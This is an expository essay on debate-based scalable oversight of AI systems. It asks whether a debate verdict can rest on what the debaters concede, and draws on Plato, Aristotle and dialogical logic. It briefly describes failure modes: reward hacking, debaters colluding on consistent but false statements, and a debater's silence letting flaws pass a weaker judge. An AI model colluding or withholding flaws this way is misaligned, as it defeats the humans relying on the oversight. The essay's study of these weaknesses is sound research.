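# Whether debate-based oversight can ground verdicts in debaters' assent

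## What debate is and what it means to rest a verdict on assent

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two systems argue over a question and a judge decides which has won. The judge may be a person or another model, and is less capable than the debaters at the task. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018 as an approach to scalable oversight, the problem of checking the work of AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Developers have since begun to train models with it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind (GDM) Alignment, describes how debate training can curb reward hacking, in which a model gets high marks from an automated grader without doing the task properly.

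The method is meant for a person who must accept or reject an answer that they could not have produced. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) starts from such a case, in which a large language model (LLM) gives its user a long derivation, or an audit of a long schedule, and the user cannot tell whether to believe it by reading it through. Asking the model for an explanation may not help, because the explanation need not match the process that produced the answer. But the user can test parts of the answer. A conference organizer who doubts that a timetable is free of clashes can pick one of its J requirements at random and check it against fixed records. If the timetable breaks at least one requirement, this check will find a fault with probability at least 1/J.

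Few questions come with records like these, so debate relies instead on a second system that gains by finding faults in what the first one says. But the judge has limited time and accepts much of what the two systems say only because neither objects to it. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates also built arguments from steps that his partner had accepted. Both practices raise the question of whether agreement can make a conclusion good or can only suggest that it is.

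### The 2018 protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following a plain-language instruction such as to pick the agent "who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

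"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge never hears most of what bears on the choice, such as the quality of the beaches or the merits of Hawaii. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because an agent that changes its line of argument has admitted defeat.

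The scheme depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question. If the claim holds, they expect training to push both agents toward honesty, and an analogy with complexity theory suggests that a limited judge could then settle questions far too hard to settle alone. Debates are used mainly in training. Once the agents have learned to play well, a user can take the opening answer without reading a debate.

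The two agents may open with the same answer. Agreement neither ends the game nor counts as a verdict, so the agents go on making statements and the judge still names one winner. Irving and colleagues regard the freedom to agree as an advantage over courtroom argument, because neither agent has to lie, and they hope that both will compete to tell the truth more convincingly. They considered rewarding both agents whenever both were honest, but decided against it. Nobody has a definition of honesty that such a reward could use, so the agents could collude on statements that sound consistent but are all false. A shared answer therefore has value in this design only because each agent had a reason to disagree.

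Later researchers have often removed the freedom to agree on an answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, mostly assigned one answer to each debater, though they also ran an "open" debate in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and the other must oppose it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines debate in a way that rules out concession, but also describes a second protocol in which participants can revise their answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use a proposer and a critic, and the critic may side with the proposer. Even debaters who must defend opposite answers to the end can leave individual steps in each other's arguments unchallenged, and they usually leave many unchallenged.

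### Weaker judges, consultants and two kinds of error

A weaker judge is a person or model that decides the debate but is less able than the debaters at the task in question. Experimenters create this gap in different ways. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave human debaters a story that the judge could not read, and let them reveal short verified quotations from it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, with non-expert people or less capable models as judges. The difference matters for assent because quotations can make up for text the judge hasn't seen, so the judge need not take the debaters' word for what it says, but they cannot make up for an inability to follow a proof.

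To test whether a second debater helps, Michael and colleagues introduced a comparison without one, called consultancy. The judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who argues for the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong one in the rest. The consultant gets twice a debater's text allowance, so the judge sees as much argument per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones and the training rewards a model for sounding truthful. Kenton and colleagues caution that it is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant must mislead in half the sessions, and they add an open version in which the consultant picks the side. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone who reviews a single model's answer by asking the model questions is already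 in a consultancy. A consultancy has no opponent whose silence the judge could interpret, and the judge alone accepts or rejects each step.

Two standards from the theory of interactive proofs measure how well any such protocol works. It is *sound* if false claims rarely win and *complete* if true claims can win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) define both precisely in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Let debater A argue for a claim and debater B against it, and let V = 1 mean that the judge accepts the claim. Let c and s be numbers with 1 ≥ c > ½ > s ≥ 0.

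- Completeness c: if the claim is true and A plays the honest strategy, then P(V = 1) ≥ c, whatever B does.
- Soundness s: if the claim is false and B plays the honest strategy, then P(V = 1) ≤ s, whatever A does.

Repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome widens the gap between c and s. Each guarantee depends on a different player being honest. If the claim is false and B also departs from the honest strategy, for instance by not pointing out a flaw that honest play would have exposed, the soundness condition places no limit on how often the judge errs.

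The two standards also conflict when the checker is human, because each additional check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Zhang and colleagues prove that a true claim passes with probability at least the product of the probabilities that each round goes right. If the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in 95 percent of rounds, this lower bound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, over ten rounds.

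### Valid steps and correct verdicts

"Sound" has another meaning in logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as *valid* if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. Soundness in this sense is a property of a single argument, whereas in the theory of debate it is a limit on how often a procedure errs.

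A valid argument can have a false conclusion. If all toasters are made of gold, and all things made of gold are time-travel devices, it follows that all toasters are time-travel devices, which is absurd. Invalid arguments can also reach true conclusions. The premises that all popes live at the Vatican and that John Paul II lives there don't imply that he is a pope, although all three statements were true during his papacy.

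A verdict in a debate is *correct* if the answer it favors is true. Experimenters usually measure correctness by comparing the judge's choice with a known answer. Validity concerns whether one step follows from another. A judge can therefore rule properly on every inference that comes up and still reach an incorrect verdict if nobody challenges a false premise.

### Three roles for assent

*Assent* is a participant's acceptance of a step in an argument, either stated or shown by not disputing the step. It is a *concession* when it comes from the side that would gain by refusing. The *ground* of a verdict is what justifies it. A ground differs from a sign that the verdict is correct, as an infection differs from the fever it causes. Assent can relate to a ground in three ways.

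Assent is **constitutive** when the agreement itself makes something so. For example, under Article 5 of the international chess federation (FIDE) rules, a game ends in a draw as soon as both players agree to one, provided that each has made at least one move. This applies even if one of them has a winning position.

**Licensing** assent permits the use of a step in a particular exchange. For example, when a party in court stipulates to a fact, the other side may build on it. The stipulation binds the parties but does not change what happened. SCOTUSblog's *A fatal stipulation* describes a US Supreme Court case, *Christian Legal Society v. Martinez*, in which a student group was held to its own lawyers' stipulation, which had narrowed the dispute, and lost.

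**Evidential** assent is only a sign that a step is true. A seller who admits that a car was once in a crash gives the buyer good reason to believe it, because the admission lowers the price.

A debater's silence can also be evidence under the right conditions. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people, Alice and Bob, see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal one pixel, which cannot be faked. If Alice misreports the color of a pixel, Bob can win by revealing it, so when he holds his pixel back he in effect admits that she is right. The inference works because Bob can see the picture, can easily prove the point and wants to win. If any of these conditions were missing, his silence would be much weaker evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on silence even more. In their account of how a system trained by debate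 would be used, no human gives feedback, and users trust one model's output as long as the other model does not point out a flaw.

### One argument, one disputed step

Irving and colleagues offer a short argument from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, that shows how much can pass in this way. The judge in the example has never studied the subject.

1. The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
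2. Forgetful functors are unique.
3. Left adjoints are unique.
4. Therefore the free functor from sets to groups is unique.

Bob defends the argument. Alice accepts steps 1 to 3 but says step 4 is a mistake. Step 4 is then the *crux*, the point that decides the disagreement. According to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, the purpose of the exchange is to move to simpler and simpler disputes until the agents reach one that a person can judge directly. The judge here does not need to know what a functor is. If this thing is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and there is only one forgetful functor, and it has only one left adjoint, then there is only one such thing. Step 4 is therefore correct, so Alice is wrong and Bob wins.

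The judge has checked that step 4 follows from steps 1, 2 and 3, but accepted those three steps on assent. Step 3 is loosely worded. Left adjoints are unique only "up to isomorphism", which means that two of them can differ while having the same structure. Mathematicians commonly use "unique" in this sense, so Alice has no reason to object. But the judge could not have known that there was anything to ask about, even if the looseness had been serious.

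How good the verdict is depends on what Alice's acceptance of the first three steps amounts to. If it is constitutive, it makes those steps good between her and Bob, and no further question arises about them. If it is licensing, it allows Bob to use the steps and stops Alice from going back to dispute step 2 after losing on step 4, since she began by naming step 4 as the first mistake. If it is evidential, it counts in the steps' favor because she is as able as Bob and could have won by refuting one of them. If step 2 contains an error that Alice failed to notice, then on the evidential reading the judge has been misled. On the licensing reading, Bob was still entitled to use the step, because Alice did accept it. On the constitutive reading, it is hard to say what her failure to notice would consist in.

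### Two questions about agreement

Alice and Bob understand all four steps and accept the first three. Does their agreement *ground* the verdict, so that the conclusion is justified for them because they share each step? Or do the steps need further support, such as a rule of inference or a proof, that doesn't depend on their agreement?

The judge's position is different because the judge has only watched Alice and Bob share the first three steps. If their agreement gives them a ground, a weaker judge may inherit it or may only learn that two capable parties found nothing to dispute. Elasky and colleagues observe both attitudes in model judges, some of which treat a critic's stance as a claim to verify and others as testimony to summarize. The judge may also disagree with the debaters, and Irving and colleagues worry about debates in which both agents accept a premise that the human judge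 believes is false.

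## Agreement in Plato's and Aristotle's dialectic

In Plato's dialogues, the person Socrates is questioning gives the verdict, whereas in a debate between AI systems an observing judge does. Socrates may argue only from what his partner has granted, and he disregards what anyone else in the room thinks.

### One witness

In Plato's *Gorgias* (translated by Lamb, 1925), Socrates seeks agreement only from the person he is arguing with. Polus, a pupil of the orator Gorgias, claims that a wrongdoer can be happy if he escapes punishment, and cites Archelaus, who murdered his way to the throne of Macedonia. Socrates disagrees, though he grants that almost everybody, Athenian or foreign, would side with Polus. He thinks such support is worthless for getting at the truth, because a man can lose in court to many respected witnesses who are lying. Socrates says he will have achieved nothing unless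 he gets Polus himself to agree, as his one witness, and that Polus likewise has to win over Socrates and can ignore everyone else. When Polus later tells him to ask anyone present, Socrates declines to take a vote.

Socrates then tries to win over that one witness, Polus. Polus says that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, but admits that doing wrong is "fouler", meaning more shameful. Socrates argues as follows.

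1. Fair things are fair because they are pleasant or beneficial, and foul things are foul because they are painful or bad.
2. So if doing wrong is fouler than suffering it, it must be more painful, or worse, or both.
3. People who do wrong are not in more pain than people who suffer it.
4. So doing wrong is worse.

Plato has Polus accept every step. Polus grants, "by this argument at least", that nobody would choose to do wrong rather than suffer it, and Socrates says he is satisfied with this "sole and single assent". Yet the argument has a gap. When Socrates explained what makes a body fair, he mentioned the onlooker's pleasure, but in step 3 he compares only the wrongdoer's pain with the victim's. If wrongdoing is fouler because it is more painful to watch, step 4 doesn't follow. Polus doesn't object, so the two men agree completely on faulty reasoning.

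Socrates soon casts doubt on what Polus granted. He tells Callicles, an Athenian with political ambitions, that anyone testing another person's soul needs knowledge, goodwill and frankness. Polus and Gorgias are wise and friendly, he says, but so bashful that they contradicted themselves in front of a large audience. Polus may therefore have called wrongdoing fouler only because he was ashamed to deny it, and the argument depends on that admission. Callicles supposedly has all three qualities, so he can't concede a point out of ignorance or shame, or to deceive a friend. Plato has Socrates conclude that whatever he and Callicles agree on needs no further test and must be true.

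Socrates treats Callicles' concession as evidence of the truth because he has ruled out the other explanations for it. He compares Callicles to the stone goldsmiths use to test gold, which shows that a metal is gold but does not make it gold. He had also told Polus, before Polus conceded anything, that the truth is never refuted.

It is hard to know how seriously Socrates means his praise of Callicles. Later in the dialogue he has to tell Callicles to stop giving answers that contradict his real opinion. Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher* (1985), quotes this passage and similar ones from other dialogues. In one, Protagoras offers to let a point stand "if you wish", and Socrates angrily refuses because he wants to test what the two of them actually think.

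Socrates says he is as glad to be refuted as to refute, but a debater in AI debate gains only by winning, so rivalry replaces goodwill. Rivalry may protect better against shame and politeness, but it does not protect against ignorance, because a debater can still miss a gap in an argument, as Polus did.

### What the partner admits to knowing

In Plato's *Meno* (translated by Lamb, 1924), Socrates also says that an answer "more suited to dialectic" must be true and must go through points that the person questioned acknowledges he knows. He has defined figure, or shape, as the one thing that always accompanies color, and Meno asks what he would say to someone who claimed not to know what color is. Socrates replies that he would tell a contentious opponent that he has made his statement and that it is the opponent's business to refute it. Among friends, he would answer in the more dialectical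 way. He then starts again from the idea of a limit, which Meno says he understands.

Truth and acknowledgment are separate requirements here, and a speaker must meet both. What people acknowledge also varies from person to person, so a definition that works for Meno may not work for somebody who has never thought about limits.

Most steps in an AI debate follow the rule Socrates applies to contentious opponents, which is that the other side must refute a claim or let it pass. A judge who has never heard of a functor is in the same position as the man who doesn't know what color is. Nobody has led that judge to the premises through anything the judge already knew.

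### Doubling the square

Later in the *Meno*, Socrates questions one of Meno's slaves, who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides of 2 feet, and the slave works out that its area is 4 square feet. Socrates then asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area, 8 square feet, would be.

The slave answers, "Clearly, Socrates, double", and sticks to this when Socrates asks again. So Socrates draws a square with sides of 4 feet. The slave can see that it contains four squares the size of the first, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 square feet, twice the area he wanted. The correct side length must be between 2 and 4 feet, and he suggests 3. But 3 × 3 = 9, which is still too large. Now he says he doesn't know.

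The length the boy needs is √8 feet, or about 2.83, and no fraction expresses it exactly. Socrates tells him he may point to the line if he would rather not calculate it. Socrates then puts together four of the original squares, making 16 square feet, and draws a diagonal across each so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square. Each diagonal cuts a square of 4 square feet in half, so the tilted square contains four halves of 2 square feet each, or 8 in all. Its side is the diagonal of the original square.

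The slave accepts the wrong answer, the doubled side, as readily as he accepts the right one, the diagonal. Socrates remarks that before the questioning the slave would have given the wrong answer to any number of people, any number of times. The slave was sincere, since Socrates tells him to answer just what he thinks, and he does. Someone who had only his answers, without the drawings, could not tell from how firmly he gave them which were false.

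The slave corrects his mistakes by counting, since he can see how many squares the larger figure contains and can multiply. Socrates leads him heavily, especially at the end, when Socrates draws the diagonals himself and the slave has little to do but say yes. But the slave doesn't have to trust Socrates, because he can count the halves.

Even then, Socrates does not think that the slave knows the answer. The slave's true opinions have been "stirred up in him, like a dream", and he would need to face the same questions many times, in different forms, before he understood the matter as well as anyone. Plato thus separates assent from knowledge in a case where every step of the final argument is correct and the person who accepted it could check it himself, which a weaker judge in a debate often can't do.

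### An unknown starting point

Plato makes the objection general in the *Republic*. In Suzanne's translation (*Definition of Dialektikè*, 2026), Socrates says that geometers only dream about reality as long as they leave their starting assumptions untouched and can't give an account of them. He asks what could turn agreement into knowledge if the starting point is unknown, and the conclusion and the steps between come from what is unknown. His partner Glaucon answers that nothing could.

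The Greek word for agreement here, *homologia*, can mean consistency among statements as well as agreement between people, and Plato seems to mean mainly consistency. The objection still applies to agreement between people, because two speakers can accept the same assumption without either having examined it.

Benson, in *Plato's philosophical method in the Republic* (2010), points out that Plato accepts the geometers' deductions as valid but objects that they treat unconfirmed hypotheses as known and obvious to everyone. Benson divides the proper method into two stages. In the proof stage, the inquirer finds a hypothesis that would settle the question and shows that the answer follows from it. In the *Meno*, for example, Socrates argues that if virtue is a kind of knowledge, it can be taught. In the confirmation stage, the inquirer checks whether the hypothesis's consequences agree with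 each other and derives the hypothesis from a higher one, continuing up to a first principle that is not a hypothesis. Benson thinks Plato would admit that few people, if any, have got that far.

Someone who has completed only the proof stage can still claim that the conclusion holds if the assumptions do. The judge of the argument about functors can claim this too, but by Plato's standard, Alice and Bob's agreement does not allow that judge to drop the "if" and claim to know the conclusion. That standard is very demanding, however, and a supervisor may be content with a verdict that is probably right. Plato's objection does not settle how much evidence the agreement of two capable people provides.

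### What a refutation proves

Near the end of his exchange with Polus, Socrates claims to have proved that what he said was true. The classicist Gregory Vlastos asked how he could have done so in his 1983 article "The Socratic Elenchus" (*elenchus* is from the Greek for "refutation"). *Socratic Philosophizing*, a survey of later scholarship, summarizes his account. Socrates' partner states a thesis *p* that he really believes. Socrates gets him to accept further premises and to agree that they imply *p* is false. Socrates then declares *p* refuted.

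In the *Charmides*, for instance, Charmides says that sound-mindedness is restraint (*p*). He also accepts that sound-mindedness is always a fine thing (*q*) and that restraint is not always a fine thing (*r*). These three statements can't all be true. Charmides gives up *p*, but he could have given up *r* instead and concluded that restraint is always fine. The argument gives him no reason for giving up one rather than the other.

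Benson (2005), in *Plato's Rationalistic Method*, thinks that a refutation can show that the partner's beliefs conflict, but not that his thesis is false. Socrates requires only that his partner believe the premises, and the partner believes the thesis too, so he has no more reason to give up the thesis than a premise. Socrates can still show that his partner lacks knowledge, assuming that people with knowledge have consistent beliefs. Benson counts 21 people in these dialogues whose claim to wisdom Socrates examines, and all of them turn out to lack it.

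Vlastos wanted to explain how Socrates could claim more. He credited him with two assumptions:

- (A) Anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
- (B) Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent.

(A) and (B) together imply that all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true. If one were false, then by (A) he would also hold true beliefs that contradicted it, but by (B) he holds no contradictory beliefs. Since Socrates accepts the premises he uses, they must be true, so the partner's thesis, which contradicts them, must be false.

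The derivation is valid, but (A) has very little support. Socrates' only evidence is his record in argument. Even a perfect record would show only that the people who disagreed with him held conflicting beliefs, not that their true beliefs contradicted their false ones, as (A) requires. Richard Kraut objected that Socrates would have to know which moral beliefs were true before he could have grounds for (A). He also doubted (B), since Socrates so often says he is puzzled about moral questions. Vlastos then conceded that (A) has no support outside the *Gorgias*, and that trying to justify it by past experience would be hopeless.

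Even if both assumptions held, Socrates' own belief in the premises, not Polus's agreement, would guarantee their truth. Polus would have to accept them only in order to be convinced himself. Kraut does not ground the conclusion in assent either. He argues that every proof has to start somewhere, and that Socrates starts from premises he himself finds compelling. Santana does give agreement some weight, because both speakers accept the premises while only one accepts the thesis. But that argument relies on a majority of two to one, and Socrates refused to settle questions by counting supporters.

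Davidson grants that some of our beliefs are almost certainly false, so by making them consistent we may lose knowledge as easily as gain it. Yet he thinks that Plato eventually returned to something like Socrates' method, with new confidence that consistency could lead to truth, and that this confidence was largely justified. His reason comes from his theory of interpretation. An interpreter works out what a speaker believes by connecting the speaker's beliefs with the things that usually cause them, and cannot do this without finding most of those beliefs true. Nobody can be wrong about nearly everything and still have beliefs that others could recognize. False beliefs are therefore surrounded by true ones, and a person who keeps removing inconsistencies will tend to lose the false ones.

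Davidson's answer is better than Vlastos's because it doesn't depend on Socrates being exceptional. It also fits the slave, who gave up his false belief about the doubled side when it conflicted with his true beliefs about counting. But it concerns a person's beliefs as a whole, and a verdict depends on a few particular premises. Suppose that nine in ten of someone's beliefs are true and that an argument uses seven of them, chosen independently at random. The chance that all seven are true is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. In practice people argue about difficult matters, where their beliefs are probably less reliable than that. Davidson's answer also assumes that a false claim will conflict with true beliefs the person already holds. A judge who has hardly any beliefs about functors has few that could conflict with a false claim about them.

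### Accepted opinions and first principles

One way to choose between a thesis and the premises that contradict it is to ask which has better support outside the conversation. The scholar Ronald Polansky suggests that Socrates relies on premises that people generally accept. Aristotle made such premises the basis of dialectic in the *Topics*, where he sets out to find a method for reasoning from them about any problem.

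Aristotle first defines deduction as an argument in which certain things are laid down and something different from them "results of necessity through them", as King (2019) gives it in *Epistemic and pragmatic approaches to deduction in Aristotle*. A **demonstration** is a deduction from premises that are true and first, meaning trustworthy in themselves and not because of anything else, or from premises derived from such principles. A **dialectical deduction** starts from accepted opinions (*endoxa*), which are views that seem true to everyone, to most people or to the wise, and among the wise to all of them, to most or to the best known.

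Socrates had dismissed the opinion of the crowd, but Aristotle lets a questioner use an opinion of the wise only if it does not go against what most people think. King adds that a premise can be acceptable even if nobody has accepted it. For example, if it is acceptable that one must treat friends well, it is also acceptable that one must not treat them badly. A premise can therefore have some standing in the discussion before the partner responds to it.

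In *Prior Analytics*, Aristotle explains that someone giving a demonstration lays down a premise without asking, while a dialectician asks the partner to choose between two contradictory statements and argues from the one chosen. But he adds that this makes "no difference to the production of a syllogism", his term for a deduction. He applies the same test of what follows to both kinds of argument, whether or not the modern claim that deduction grew out of debate is true.

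Aristotle illustrates the test with simple examples. From "every man is an animal" and "no horse is a man", nothing follows about whether horses are animals. To show this, he replaces "horse" with "stone". The new premises have the same form and are also true, yet all horses are animals and no stones are. If an answerer agreed that "no horse is an animal" followed from the first pair of premises, he would be mistaken, even if the questioner agreed with him.

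Agreement cannot make a premise a first principle either. In King's translation of the *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle calls it naive to think that a premise is a principle just because it is acceptable and true. It must also be primary in the subject under discussion. People who argue only dialectically need only check that their premises are as acceptable as possible. Their argument succeeds as dialectic even if the term meant to connect its parts only seems to do so. Anyone who wants the truth has to look at how things are. A dialectical argument can therefore follow the rules of dialectic and still reach a false conclusion.

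Aristotle warns in the *Topics* that agreement can be merely apparent, because the questioner and the answerer may accept the same sentence but understand a word in it differently. A questioner can exploit this to draw false conclusions, unless the answerer knows the word's different senses. Aristotle considers the trick foreign to dialectic and allows it only when there is no other way to argue. Alice and Bob both understood "unique" in the mathematicians' sense, but their judge did not.

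Aristotle also changes what an answerer is supposed to do. In his view, a good answerer makes it appear that any absurd result is the fault of the position and not of the person defending it. The answerer can therefore defend a view he doesn't hold, which Socrates would not have allowed Protagoras to do. Instead of requiring sincerity, Aristotle advises the answerer to admit particular cases that are true and generally accepted, and to try to meet a universal claim with a counterexample. A concession from such an answerer is weaker evidence of what he believes than of what he could find no good reason to refuse.

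## What concessions and rules each do in logical dialogue games

Aristotle's answerer must decide for himself which premises to grant. Around 1960, the German logicians Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz designed a game in which fixed rules determine much of what each speaker must grant. Because every rule is explicit, readers can see how much of a result comes from the concessions and how much from the rules.

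The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) links the game to the passage in the *Gorgias* where Socrates wants only Polus as his witness. In its loose summary, the two share the idea that, within an argument, the best grounding an assertion can have is that the opponent has already conceded it or that it follows from what she has conceded.

### Challenges and defenses

One player, the proponent (P), states a thesis. The other, the opponent (O), tries to show that P can't defend it. They take turns, and each later move either challenges a statement by the other player or answers a challenge. One set of rules specifies how to challenge and defend each kind of statement.

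| Statement | Challenge | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Ask for A, or ask for B | State the half requested |
| A or B | Ask for one of the two | State A, or state B |
| If A, then B | State A | State B |
| Not A | State A | None |
| Everything is F | Name a thing | State that this thing is F |
| Something is F | Ask for an example | Name a thing and state that it is F |

These rules are the same for both players, and according to Lorenzen and Lorenz, they give the logical words their meaning. "And" differs from "or" because the challenger picks which half of an "and" statement the speaker must defend, while the speaker picks which half of an "or" statement to defend.

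A second set of rules governs the course of play. P begins by stating the thesis. Both players then choose a limit on how often they may repeat a move, so that every play ends. A player who has no move left on their turn loses. Under the *Formal Rule*, P may state an elementary sentence (one with no logical words) only if O has stated it first. This rule doesn't apply to O.

Let *p* be "it is raining" and *q* be "it is cold", and let P's thesis be "if *p* and *q*, then *p*". Leaving out the choice of limits, the play goes like this:

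0. P states the thesis.
1. O challenges it by stating "*p* and *q*", since the way to challenge an "if" statement is to state its first part.
2. P would like to answer with *p*, but O has not yet stated *p* by itself, so the Formal Rule forbids it. Instead he challenges move 1 by asking for the left half.
3. O states *p*.
4. P states *p*, which answers the challenge O made in move 1.

O can't challenge *p*, because it contains no logical words, and she has no other move. P wins.

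P has won with O's own words, but O said that it was raining because of the rules, not because she believed it. She could challenge the thesis only by saying "*p* and *q*", and she then had to assert whichever half P asked for. The logician Wilfrid Hodges has remarked that some attacks in these games amount to helping the adversary, as O's does here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the availability of elementary statements in a debate does not commit anyone to their truth. O's assent therefore licenses P to use *p* in this play, but it is no evidence about the weather. Polus had more freedom, because he could have denied that doing wrong is fouler than suffering it and gone on arguing.

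### One concession under two rules

Suppose P's thesis is "*p* or not *p*". O challenges it by asking him to state one of the two. He can't state *p*, because she hasn't, so he states "not *p*". She challenges this by stating *p*, and a "not" statement has no defense. But now that O has stated *p*, the Formal Rule no longer stops P from stating it. If he could go back to her first challenge and answer it again, this time with *p*, he would win.

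Whether P can go back to an earlier challenge depends on the logic. Unlike classical logic, intuitionistic logic, which constructive mathematicians use, does not accept "*p* or not *p*" as a general law. In the intuitionistic game, a player may answer only the latest open challenge, and only once, so P loses. In the classical game, he may answer an earlier challenge again, within his limit on repeats, and he wins.

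The rules in the table are identical in the two games, and O concedes *p* at the same point in both. Her concession is useless to P in one game and decisive in the other because the games differ in a rule about the order of answers, which she never conceded. The players could agree beforehand on which rule to use, but they cannot express that agreement through any move within the game.

### Winning a play and having a winning strategy

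P can win a play even when the thesis is not valid. One such thesis is "*p*, and if *p*, then *p*", for example "it is raining, and if it is raining, it is raining". This is false on a dry day, so logic alone can't establish it. Suppose O challenges it by asking for the right half. P states "if *p*, then *p*", O challenges that by stating *p*, and P repeats *p* and wins. P wins only because O asked for the wrong half. If she had asked for the left half, he would have had to state *p* before she did, and he would have lost.

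P can also lose with a valid thesis. "Either *p* and *q*, or if *p*, then *p*" is always true because its second half is. But if P chooses to defend the first half, O asks him for *p* and he has no answer.

Logicians in this tradition therefore define validity by strategies. A strategy for P specifies his reply to anything O might do, and it is a *winning strategy* if he wins every play in which he follows it. A thesis is valid if P has a winning strategy for it. In 1985 Walter Felscher proved that, in the intuitionistic game, P has a winning strategy for exactly the formulas provable by a standard method. Nicolas Clerbout later did the same for a version of the classical game. The results of single plays couldn't match validity in this way, because anyone can see who has won a finished play, but no mechanical procedure can determine the validity of every first-order formula.

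An AI debate is a single play, so when Alice accepted the first three steps of Bob's argument about functors, the judge saw only what one opponent did, not what every possible opponent could have done. The strength of that evidence depends on how well Alice chose her challenge. Suppose a thesis joins ten claims with "and", only one of them is indefensible, and O may challenge the thesis just once. If O picks a claim at random, P wins nine times out of ten, even though the thesis is not valid. A trained debater should choose much better than chance, but her choice still only gives evidence about the claims she leaves unchallenged, without establishing them.

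### Adding a subject matter

Critics complain that the standard game is too formal because players can ask for reasons only when a statement contains logical words. Nobody can ask O why she thinks it is raining, for example. Shahid Rahman and colleagues have developed a version called Immanent Reasoning, in which players can also ask for the reason behind an elementary statement. A player who states that a man is from Senegal might respond by producing the man's passport.

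The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from arithmetic. P states that 2 is a natural number, and O concedes at the start that 0 is a natural number. A special rule obliges any player who has called *n* a natural number to say the same of its successor, if asked. P asks twice, so O has to grant first that the successor of 0 is a natural number, and then that the successor of the successor of 0 is too. P then cites the definition of 2 as the successor of the successor of 0, and wins.

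O freely conceded only the claim about 0. The rule for natural numbers required her to make the other two concessions, and the rest followed from the definition of 2. Rahman and colleagues thus brought the subject matter into the dialogue, but they first had to write rules for that subject, and each new subject needs its own. Nobody has such rules for most of the questions people would want to ask an AI system.

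### The Prover and the Skeptic

Lorenzen and Lorenz start from rules. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction*, starts from what proofs are for, which she thinks is to persuade somebody of a conclusion and to show why it is true. She draws on historians who trace deductive proof to the Greek habit of public debate. In her reconstruction, a Prover tries to establish a conclusion and a Skeptic tries to block it, though not at all costs. The Skeptic can do three things:

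- grant a premise for the sake of argument
- offer a counterexample, which is a situation where the premises of a step are true and its conclusion is false
- ask for clarification when a step is not convincing enough.

Granting a premise for the sake of argument is licensing assent, and people have to learn to give it. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, Dutilh Novaes retells an experiment by the psychologist Alexander Luria, who worked with unschooled peasants in Uzbekistan in the 1930s. Luria's team told one man that all bears are white in the Far North, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. When they asked him what color the bears there were, he replied that he had never seen them and so could not say. He would assent only to what he could vouch for, so the deduction could not begin.

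The second move explains why the steps of a proof have to preserve truth. If true premises guarantee a true conclusion at every step, then no counterexample exists and the Prover has a winning strategy, one that succeeds whatever the Skeptic does.

This doesn't explain why the steps must also be small. Dutilh Novaes imagines a Prover who states the axioms of arithmetic and then concludes Fermat's last theorem in one step. No counterexample to this step exists, because Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, but no mathematician would accept it as a proof. Since big steps suit a Prover who only wants to win, Dutilh Novaes attributes small steps to the cooperative side of the exchange, where the Prover also wants the Skeptic to understand. How small they must be depends on the reader, so a textbook for students spells out more than a journal article does.

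The Skeptic's assent matters to whether a step is clear enough, but not to whether it preserves truth. Before Wiles's proof, no Skeptic could have found a counterexample to Fermat's theorem, yet nobody knew that the one-step argument for it preserved truth. Clarity depends on who is listening. The first three steps of the argument about functors were clear enough for Alice but not for the judge. Bob could in principle break them into smaller steps until the judge followed each one, but Alice's acceptance doesn't make them clear to the judge.

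### A Skeptic who has fallen silent

Although written proofs have only one voice, Dutilh Novaes argues that the Skeptic's role has been absorbed into the method. She regards the doubling of the square in the *Meno* as a proof in the form of an actual dialogue, and Euclid's *Elements* as what such proofs became once mathematicians wrote for absent readers. A mathematician now has to foresee the objections. The Skeptic's tasks have become the requirements that every step be immune to counterexamples and that the proof be detailed enough for its audience.

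A commenter on Dutilh Novaes's post objected that she wavers between explaining where proof came from and explaining what it is. As history, the account needs more evidence than she gives, and even if correct, it may tell us little about proofs today. As a claim about the nature of proof, it is false if it means that a proof is literally a dialogue. If it means only that dialogue is a helpful way to think about proofs, it says little more than that one mathematician plays two parts, like a doctor who treats himself.

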